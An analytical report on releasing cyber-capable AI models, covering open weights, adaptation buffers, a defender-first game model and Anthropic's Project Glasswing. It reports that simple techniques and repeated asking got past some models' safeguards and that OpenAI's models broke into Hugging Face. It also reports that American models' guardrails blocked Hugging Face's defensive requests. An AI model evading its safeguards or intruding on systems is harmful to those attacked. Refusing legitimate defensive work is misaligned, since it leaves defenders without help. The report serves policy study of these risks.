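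In practice, attackers have often had few effective safeguards to remove. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but government testers have had similar experiences. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got round this by asking again. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

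Researchers are working on safeguards that would still work after a model's weights are published, such as training that makes the model resist tampering, or encryption that lets only authorised users modify it. Özcan and colleagues consider these promising but immature. Licence terms are weaker still. Meta's licence forbade military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

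### The benefits of openness and a tiered release

Open weights are valuable for some of the same reasons they are dangerous. A hospital could run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and the supplier could not change or withdraw the model later. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the weights. Bernardi and colleagues argue that openness also spreads decision-making power and limits the dominance of a few companies.

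Openness can also help with security. Axios reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests for help. The larger economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, 98% more than a year earlier, but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited.

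Özcan and colleagues propose to keep most of these benefits by making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Developers would continue to publish the weights of most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and they accept that most of the world might then go without them.

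The sandbox seems the most useful part of this proposal. Letting verified researchers download a dangerous model is much riskier, because one leak would make it available to everyone, as happened with Llama. UK Biobank's data can leak in the same way, but a leaked medical record can't help anyone build a weapon.

A tiered system also needs developers to agree on what counts as dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. These benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for comparing their risks.

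### The adaptation buffer

If a capability will eventually spread, defenders need to use the time before it does. Toner proposes treating the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She would start the buffer earlier, as soon as developers can clearly see the capability coming. If tests showed that a new hacking ability was three months away, and open models took six months to match the first closed model that had it, defenders would have nine months to prepare.

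Developers can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance by running uplift trials, or by delaying wide access. Toner supports both but objects to relying on withholding indefinitely. Even a short delay helps a little. Z.ai's two-week delay added about a tenth to the four months that had passed since Mythos Preview was announced.

Bernardi and colleagues divide possible preparations into three kinds, according to when they take effect. For an attack on a power grid, governments could discourage attackers by agreeing to prosecute them across borders. Operators could use AI to detect and block intrusions. If the attack succeeded anyway, spare equipment and a rehearsed repair plan would restore power sooner. Of the three, only detecting and blocking intrusions depends on keeping up with the attackers' software.

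### What defenders can do in a few months

Repairing software is the quickest job. According to Mosk, companies with early access to Mythos Preview found many more flaws than before and still fixed reported ones just as fast. He also cites research showing that when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, half of such flaws stay unpatched for more than nine days after the attack is detected. The average is 34 days because some take much longer. A buffer of four to seven months is enough for most repairs of this kind.

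Users then have to install the fix, a step Mosk's data do not cover. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the browser's engineers normally keep detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, mainly to protect people who are slow to update. This secrecy is getting harder to maintain, because attackers can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

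Other cyber defences take longer. Toner suggests a large programme to teach the operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks and help them change how they work. She also suggests incentives to put the best models into widely used defensive software, and wants plans for recovering from a major attack. A government could write a recovery plan within the buffer, but training thousands of water companies and hospitals would probably take years.

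Almost everything useful in biosecurity is slow. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast, and most people waited longer for a dose. Work on a vaccine for an engineered virus might not be able to start until somebody had released it. The buffer is therefore better spent on measures that work against many pathogens. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert in either field, lists several:

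- Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers and the sequences they request. They could start fairly soon, though a terrorist would look for a company that didn't.
- Governments could stockpile protective equipment, which is mostly a matter of money and factory capacity.
- Health agencies could expand the monitoring that detects an outbreak early, but they would need staff and laboratories in many places.
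- Researchers could develop broad-spectrum antivirals or a universal flu vaccine. This is the most uncertain of the four, and it could easily take longer than any plausible buffer.

Toner thought the buffer for one biological capability, helping novices make known pathogens, had already begun when she wrote. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Governments that wait for proof of such help before starting the slow measures will waste part of the buffer.

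### Resilience or a single chokepoint

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should put resilience ahead of restrictions on AI companies. Access controls rely on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat them. They see no AI equivalent of uranium enrichment, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. If a government has neglected its other defences in the meantime, the damage will be greater when the controls fail.

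An example with invented numbers shows the strength of this argument. Suppose one country prevents 90% of attacks by keeping a dangerous model away from most attackers. Once an equivalent model is freely available, restricting access prevents none. A second country has three independent defences, each of which stops half of the attacks that reach it, so 12.5% get through. If one defence fails, 25% get through. A country with both the access control and the three defences would let through 1.25% at first, and 12.5% after losing control of access.

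The example also shows why resilience need not replace withholding. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, though they think governments need a strong justification for extraordinary intervention. The example's weak point is its assumption that the defences are independent, since a model that could help with every stage of an attack might weaken all three at once.

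Kapoor and Narayanan, like Kurzweil, draw on the history of self-spreading programs, which society dealt with without restricting access to computers. Companies instead paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their operating systems and got better at distributing fixes. Automated tools later became far better than people at finding certain flaws, and developers released these tools for anyone to use. Defenders benefited most, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was rough, and that at one stage 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

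This is good evidence about finding flaws but weaker about the models of 2026, because the older tools mostly relied on a skilled person to turn a flaw into an attack. Mythos Preview wrote the exploits itself, and Kimi K3.1 Pro carried out whole attacks on simulated networks. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies cannot repair their systems as quickly as a browser maker. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that these organisations are at real risk, and would extend AI-assisted security testing and rewards for reporting flaws to them.

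In biology, they want to safeguard the steps that come after someone obtains the information. Governments could have DNA orders screened, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for ways around these controls. These measures would also hinder an attacker who had never used AI, but they would do less against a trained biologist who already had a laboratory and the materials.

Resilience also requires many more people to act. A government can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, but resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US federal government does badly. They may be right that it should learn to do this better, but if that takes ten years, many six-month buffers will pass before the government can make good use of them.

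Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive at once, or infrastructure operators might find it extremely difficult to change their practices. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders with no buffer. AISI thinks its tests probably understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

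For pandemic viruses, a delay of a few months is too short to develop most of the medicines and vaccines that would make publication safe. All developers of open-weight models would have to hold back for years.

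## Why the order of access matters: a model of defender-first release

Defender-first release means giving a dangerous model to those who protect systems before others can obtain the same capability. For software, even a few months' head start over attackers can matter. The idea grew out of an older practice among people who find software flaws and have to decide when to publish them.

### The 90-day norm

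Publishing a software flaw as soon as it is found would inform attackers, but if the finder tells only the company responsible for the software, it might do nothing. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise that *FLARE-AI* (2026) traces back three decades. The finder reports the flaw privately, gives the company time to repair it, and then publishes the details.

At first, the company that made the software usually chose when a flaw would be made public. Google's security researchers worked this way for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that many repairs took over six months and some never came. The team therefore set a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 companies had fixed 95.5% of its reported flaws in time.

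Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, if a company patches a flaw 47 days after the team reports it, the team publishes the details on day 77, so that users have 30 days to install the patch. If the company has no patch by day 90, the team normally publishes anyway. The deadline is seven days instead of 90 if attackers are already using the flaw.

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for this system to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the company must patch it before anyone else finds it, and deriving an exploit from the patch must take long enough for users to update.

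AI weakens all three. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year, which implies a chance of only 1.4% in 90 days. But the Linux kernel documentation page *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. In October 2026, details of two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, leaked before the planned announcement, according to The Hacker News. Three parties had reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and *SoK* notes that attackers were trying to exploit it before the secrecy period ended.

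Working backwards from a patch to an exploit has also become much faster. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches. The model produced its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about twelve hours.

Even a hint about a flaw may now be enough to find an exploit. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found one from a rough idea of the flaw. This raises a concern about a trial that Willis (2025) announced at Project Zero, in which the team names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw.

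So far, these demonstrations are ahead of what attackers do in practice. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that the US government lists as exploited within 90 days of disclosure, and found that the median time to listing stayed between two and five days every year from 2022 to 2026. The 90-day norm is under strain, but the public record does not yet show it failing on a large scale.

### The game

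*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, moves the timing decision from the person who finds a flaw to the company that builds the model. It describes a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond to it. The developer moves first, and a defender and an attacker then race over the same flaws:

1. The developer chooses a window, the number of rounds during which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is a public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the old model for the whole game.
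2. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually.
3. The attacker has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use it in every remaining round. Once a patch has shipped, the attacker can instead compare the old and new versions of the program and work backwards to an exploit.

Each side attempts one step per round. A better model makes success more likely, and a side that fails can try again in the next round. The defender's route is longer because a company has to make sure a patch doesn't break the product, while an attacker only needs something that works.

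When the attacker uses an exploit, the damage in that round is:

*damage = d × (1 − c)*

Here *d* is the damage the exploit would do in one round if nobody had installed the patch, and *c* is the share of systems that have installed it. *c* is zero until the patch ships, then rises by a fixed amount, *ρ*, each round until it reaches one. If *ρ* is 0.11, about a third of systems have the patch three rounds after it ships, and an attack in that round does about two thirds of *d*.

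The developer wants to limit this damage, but it loses something for every round it keeps the model from the public. Landolt and colleagues find its best choice by solving the race for every possible window, working backwards from the last round, and subtracting the loss from the delay.

### A simplified example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each step has a 0.25 probability of success per round with the old model and 0.5 with the new one, so a step takes an average of four rounds with the old model and two with the new. An exploit takes two steps, and a patch takes three steps plus one round to ship. The window lasts until the race is over.

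| Release | Average rounds to an exploit | Average rounds to a shipped patch | Chance that the exploit comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | 8 | 13 | 74% |
| Public release | 4 | 7 | 81% |
| Defender-first release | 8 | 7 | 44% |

Public release cuts the attacker's average lead from five rounds to three, but the attacker wins the race slightly more often because the new model doesn't shorten the one round it takes to ship a patch. Only defender-first release puts the defender ahead on average, though the attacker still wins 44% of the time.

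The most important omission from this example is slow installation. Suppose each side takes exactly its average time, the attacker strikes in every round once the exploit is ready, and users take nine rounds to install the patch. The total damage is 9*d* under embargo, 7*d* under public release and about 3.1*d* under defender-first release. If installation takes three rounds, the totals fall to 6*d*, 4*d* and 0.3*d*. In this version, all the damage under defender-first release occurs on systems that haven't installed an available patch.

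The example also ignores a second way for attackers to find the flaw, which is to study the patch. They can do this soon after it ships, however far behind they started. Beyond a certain point, defenders therefore gain less from a longer head start than from installing patches faster.

### Calibration and results

Landolt and colleagues' game lasts 48 rounds of one week each. They based the installation rate on a report that software companies need about 63 days on average to fix a flaw across their systems, so in the game every system has the patch nine weeks after it ships. No one can directly observe how likely a model is to complete a step in a given week, so they asked a panel of five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, to estimate it from published test results.

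The panel's figures follow the same pattern as the simplified example. If both sides had Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker would need an average of 11.7 weeks to produce an exploit for a single flaw, and the defender would need 13.2 weeks to ship a patch. If both had Mythos Preview, the times would fall to 7.1 and 10.2 weeks, and the attacker's lead would double. If only the defender had Mythos Preview, the defender would finish first, in 10.2 weeks against the attacker's 11.7.

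In the full game with two flaws, better models help the defender little if both sides get them. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's total loss falls only from 13.79 to 13.22, in units of one week's full damage. If the attacker stays one generation behind, the loss falls to 9.47.

The estimated best defender-first window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with public release, it reduces the defender's loss by 3.48 units and brings attack frequency back down to 0.27. To check how much this result depends on the panel's estimates, the researchers randomly redrew them 150 times for each of four model upgrades. A defender-first window of some length was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade.

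The preference for defender-first release is much better supported than the figure of 24 weeks. The best window drops to 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two. A higher cost of delay also shortens it, and the researchers had no public data on that cost, so they set it at 5% of a week's full damage. A real developer would count its own lost sales, while other people would suffer most of the damage from an early release. The developer may therefore prefer a shorter window than the one that is best for society.

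The window also has to end when attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic comparison that Lbath and colleagues cite, it developed complete exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Defenders had lost nearly all of their advantage in this skill well before the 24 weeks ended.

### How well the assumptions hold

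The panel is a weak basis for precise numbers. Its members are five copies of one model, which are even more likely than five human experts to share a mistake, and the random redraws capture only the disagreement among those copies. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a shipped patch into an exploit, yet Xiao and colleagues saw it succeed with 8 of 18 Firefox patches, or 44%, in half a day. They tested the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, which is easier to attack than the whole browser, but the panel's estimate still looks low.

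Landolt and colleagues found that their results hardly depend on this rate. When attackers can first study a patch may matter more. In the game, they can't do so until the patch ships, but Firefox is open-source, and its fixes were public for a median of 19 days before users received them. The open-weight GLM-5.3 can also exploit such fixes, so an attacker doesn't need the newest model to benefit.

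Repairs may also be slower and less certain than the game assumes. In a sample of 1,417 disclosures, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix had been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, with no clear improvement from AI. Outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that finders sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that selected their reports more carefully, though these programmes also differ in other ways. The game has a single defender that finds and repairs its own flaws, and early access probably helps most in that case.

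Not every user installs a patch within nine weeks. CyberScoop reports that the organisations Verizon studied in 2025 had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. If a fifth of systems never receive a patch, an attacker can do 0.2*d* of damage every round. After 20 rounds, this adds 4*d* of damage, whichever side got the model first.

The game assumes full observability, so the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw. Real defenders rarely know this. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the defender too strong, but argue that it doesn't change which release is best, because the benefit comes from having the better model. That is plausible with two or three flaws, but a company with thousands would have to guess which to repair first, and could waste much of its head start on flaws that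 no attacker was pursuing.

The model also has only one attacker, who takes one step a week. In the simplified example, the exploit comes before the patch 44% of the time under defender-first release. With five attackers working independently, at least one beats the patch 88% of the time. Defenders can search in parallel too, but usually a single maintainer has to test and ship the patch. On the other hand, the model's attacker cares only about doing damage. Real attackers have costs and may want to stay hidden, so each would probably attack less often.

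Finally, the developer has to know who the defenders are and trust them not to leak the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), an earlier argument for giving defenders better access, proposes three approaches: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. In general, the more capable the model, the more mature an organisation's security must be before it gets access. This reduces the risk of leaks but excludes many of the organisations that most need help, which have to wait for their suppliers' patches.

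Google Project Zero normally refuses to share unpublished flaws with affected third parties, because it has seen such sharing increase the risk of leaks, slow down patches and produce inconsistent rules about who is included. A developer that gives partners early access to a model faces the same problem. If each of 50 partners independently had a 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%.

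A leak could be worse than a public release for anyone the developer didn't invite. In the simplified example, an attacker with the leaked model needs 4 rounds on average, while a defender still using the old one needs 13. The developer could limit the harm by giving everyone access as soon as it discovered a leak, but it might not discover the leak for weeks.

### Why biology may be different

Landolt and colleagues model only software, and several steps of their game have no good equivalent for pathogens. A company can fix a flaw it finds in its browser before anyone exploits it, but a researcher who works out how a virus could evade immunity can't patch the immune system. A 90-day deadline would pressure no one, because no vendor is responsible for the repair.

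A vaccine is the closest thing to a patch, but trials and manufacturing take up much of the time needed to produce one. Suppose they add 40 weeks to the defender's route in the simplified example, whichever model the defender uses. The attacker would then be ahead by an average of 45 weeks under embargo, 43 under public release and 39 under defender-first release, so the order of access would make little difference.

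The damage formula doesn't fit contagious viruses either. A software attacker has to keep using an exploit, and does less harm as more people install the patch. But a virus can keep spreading after a single release, so most of the damage may occur before anyone has a vaccine to distribute.

The game also assumes that an attacker with the old model will eventually succeed by trying again. That is reasonable for a skilled hacker, but a novice who can't make a virus with today's models might never manage it. Keeping the new model from that person could prevent the attack, a benefit the game leaves out. Early access might still help vaccine researchers or companies that screen DNA orders, but a developer could not use their head start to judge when it had become safe to give everyone else the same capability.

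## Project Glasswing: what happened when selected organisations got the model first

Anthropic tried defender-first release on real software with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It said that it would not make the model generally available, and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable.

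### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic saw signs early in training that the model would be very capable. Before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February, the company spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour, the first time it had done this for any model. In Anthropic's tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company concluded that wide access could speed up attacks as well as repairs. The public learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune reported on draft blog posts that Anthropic had accidentally left in a public database.

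Britain's AISI tested the model independently. Mosk reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated, undefended company network. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview was clearly better than its rivals at writing exploits. On a test used by CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. On an academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, it produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120, so both models failed on more than 80% of the flaws.

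Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In the company's Firefox tests, the model ran code of its choosing in 72.4% of attempts, but almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Without those, the rate fell below 5%. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

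Attackers need exploits, while defenders mostly need to find flaws, although a working exploit also helps defenders see which flaws are urgent. Epoch AI's review therefore supports Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public, but leaves more doubt about how much Glasswing's partners would gain from access.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself. The others were the large technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined.

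The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work, and the programme was meant to help them defend their own products and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, again without naming them. The expansion covered the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. A week later, the company released Fable 5 to the public. A US government directive then interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for part of the month.

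Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg News reported that a few people in a private Discord channel had gained unauthorised access to the model on the day of the announcement. They used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models.

This intrusion was much less serious than a theft of the weights, because a developer can cut off an intruder who is using a model on its servers. But it shows that vetting the partners is not enough, because a breach at another company gave the intruders what they needed. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would have had more reason to look for such an opening than a few people on Discord.

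### How the partners' disclosures changed

Mosk used public records to measure what the partners did with their head start. When a company or researcher discloses a software flaw, it normally gets an entry in an international catalogue that gives an identification number, a date, the affected products and often the finder's name. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. To see which flaws attackers had used, he matched the entries with two lists of known attacks, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and one from VulnCheck, a security firm.

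Disclosure counts rise and fall for many reasons, so just comparing the partners before and after April would prove little. Mosk also needed companies without the model for comparison. He chose Chinese firms because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could have joined Glasswing.

His main comparison covers 13 partners (the original twelve and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. If disclosures in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any difference in growth is the effect of access.

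By this measure, access raised the partners' disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 more flaws a month for the average partner, which had been disclosing 29. Disclosures of the most damaging flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their previous level. Disclosures of memory errors, which AI finds easily because they make a program crash, roughly doubled. So did disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file.

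Two further results suggest that these were new discoveries. The average partner's monthly disclosures of flaws found by its own staff rose from about 4 to about 32. The median time between reserving an identification number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which would not have happened if the companies had been clearing out old reports.

The averages hide large differences between companies. The table gives disclosures per month for some of the firms in Mosk's data.

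| Company | Status | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Launch partner | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | Launch partner | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | Launch partner | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Launch partner | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a named partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | Not a named partner | 64 | 53 | 144 |
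| Tenda | Chinese, excluded | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Huawei | Chinese, excluded | 19 | 16 | 12 |

### How much of the rise was due to the model

Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. They are among the world's largest software makers, with large security teams, and might have found more flaws in 2026 even without the model. But Mosk found no significant difference between the two groups' trends in the months before the partners got access. He also found no effect when he tested April 2025 as a false launch date.

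This makes it unlikely that the partners were just continuing an earlier trend, but it can't rule out other changes at about the same time. A company that joins a well-publicised security programme, with free credits, may also move more engineers on to security, and some of the increase would then be due to the extra staff.

The Chinese firms are also an imperfect match. Even the 27 largest and best-known disclosed only about five flaws a month on average, and the two with the most disclosures, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. Mosk also added Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too, but they barely changed the result because they had only ten flaws between them in the period.

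A more natural comparison is with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Relative to these companies, the partners' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and this result is less statistically certain. Mosk had to end the comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. The partners' lead over the Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months, so the shorter period may partly explain the lower figure. The figure could also be too low if Anthropic admitted some of the 26 in April without naming them.

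Another difficulty is that the Chinese firms had no access to any Anthropic model, not only Mythos Preview. The partners could use Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February and was already good at finding flaws. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from that month, the estimated increase in disclosures due to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. However, a method that gives more weight to the largest companies suggests that disclosures roughly tripled.

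All these estimates show an increase, but the headline figure makes its size look much more certain than it is. The later months are especially hard to interpret. Oracle's disclosures, for example, rose more after June than those of any partner in the table. Oracle may have joined Glasswing in the expansion, or it may have used other AI tools, which were improving quickly. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic has not published the full list of members. Publishing it would make the programme much easier to evaluate.

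The results also provide little evidence of what smaller organisations could do with such a model. Microsoft can assign hundreds of people to check and fix the problems a model finds, but a hospital with two IT staff might learn about more problems without being able to fix them.

### Whether attackers used the new disclosures

Mosk found no sign that the additional disclosures led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell afterwards by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

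However, both before and after the launch, the partners together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share fell because the partners disclosed more flaws that attackers didn't exploit. For example, if companies go from disclosing 400 flaws a month to 800 and attackers exploit 6 a month throughout, the share falls from 1.5% to 0.75%, even though nobody has prevented an attack.

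Glasswing may still have prevented some attacks, since attackers might eventually have found the flaws that its partners repaired. But most of the secret exploits in use in the summer of 2026 probably dated from before the launch, so any fall in attacks would take time to appear. So far, the data support the more limited conclusion that a large increase in disclosures did not cause a large increase in attacks.

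Even that conclusion rests on small numbers. Within three months of publication, attackers had exploited 59 of the partners' flaws and 8 of the Chinese firms'. Attacks on Chinese products also come to light much later, a median of 175 days after publication, whereas half of the exploited flaws in partners' products were already under attack on the day of publication. Compared with the 26 large companies outside China, the share of partners' flaws exploited within three months fell by about two thirds, but the fall in the share exploited within one month was not statistically significant. Mosk can rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall, and he calls the drop in the share suggestive.

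Researchers often publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw. The number of partners' flaws with such code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers may have ignored most of this code because they already had enough ways in, but they may start to use more of it if AI lets them carry out many more attacks at once.

### The repair bottleneck

Mosk's results are encouraging about flaws that companies have fixed and disclosed, but the situation looks much worse for known flaws that remain unrepaired. Anthropic said in May that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of which they had not yet disclosed.

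Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws found with AI. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had gone to maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software. Only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, but this would have to be very common for the true share to be much higher.

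In September, the security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated an even lower figure, according to Dark Reading, with maintainers having fixed less than 1% of all the flaws discovered, including those not yet disclosed. Garrity also noted that Mythos rated about 90% of the bugs it found as high severity, while maintainers rated closer to 60% that way. Exaggerated ratings waste time, because a maintainer with hundreds of reports uses severity to decide which to read first.

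Mosk, by contrast, found no slowdown. He looked at flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software companies. The partners repaired these as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source programs for users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix for a partner's flaw.

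Both findings can be true. Mosk acknowledges that his measures of repair time could miss a growing backlog, because they leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or disclosed. His figures imply about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 partners. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take nearly two years. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 came from a larger group of organisations, but it suggests that the partners were finding flaws much faster than they could deal with them.

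The two sets of figures also describe different kinds of software. Most of Mosk's partners are rich companies that repair their own products. The ledger covers reports sent to the maintainers of other software, many of whom have little time or money for security. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, disclosed hardly more flaws after the launch than before. This fits the low repair rates that Lbath and colleagues found for flaws reported in bulk.

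Open-source projects can fix flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox flaws in a single release, but it employs engineers who know the browser and can test and ship repairs. Whether someone is paid to fix the software probably matters more than whether its code is public.

A backlog is dangerous because anyone else who finds an unrepaired flaw can exploit it. Once attackers could download GLM-5.3, they could search the same programs themselves. The defenders' head start had helped very little with any flaw that was still unrepaired by then.

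Anthropic launched another programme, OSS Scanner, in October. It offers free scans to eligible open-source projects that opt in. AI models write the reports, and no one checks them before they go out. Anthropic concedes that its reports were mostly poor in early 2026 but says they have become much better.

Letting projects opt in is sensible because it lets maintainers decide when they are ready for more reports. But scanning only helps find flaws, which has already become easy. Maintainers also need people to confirm the flaws, write repairs and check that nothing else breaks. Anthropic's original $4 million in donations comes to about $800 for each flaw in the ledger, which wouldn't pay for many hours of an experienced engineer's time. AI can write some of the repairs, but somebody who understands the program still has to approve them.

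### Small organisations and independent researchers

Choosing large software makers first helps many organisations outside Glasswing, because Microsoft protects millions of small businesses when it repairs Windows. But a small business may also depend on a specialised booking system or a custom website built years ago, and none of the partners was responsible for those. In The New York Times, Brett Goldstein argued that Mythos put individuals and smaller teams at a disadvantage. The June expansion reached some important services, such as water and healthcare, but 200 organisations are a tiny fraction of those that attackers target.

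Independent researchers were left out too. Many earn money through bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. After April they were competing with the companies' own staff, who had a better model.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, judging by researchers without that background. They reported about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China. They were also as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they seem to have switched to other software rather than stopped looking for flaws.

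This may have spread some of Glasswing's benefits. If Microsoft needs less outside help, a researcher can spend that time on a smaller company's product. But the effect was modest, at about one fewer flaw per person every two years among researchers who had done most of their earlier work on partners' software. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch, and Mosk could not measure whether the researchers earned less.

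Overall, outside reports to the average partner tripled, from about 18 a month to 54, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have been using public AI models, in which case the partners were handling outside reports found with AI as well as their own discoveries.

### European banks and excluded countries

Access also varied by country. Within hours of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in financial executives to warn them about the model. Several American banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America, began testing it, but many European banks could not test it. The French company Mistral AI began developing its own model in response, while Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

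These reactions are consistent, since a central banker can be glad that criminals don't have a model and still want the banks in her region to have it. European banks face many of the same attackers as American ones, so there was little security reason to treat them differently. Anthropic may have found it easier to start with companies and regulators it knew, but including a few large European banks in the first group would probably have added little risk.

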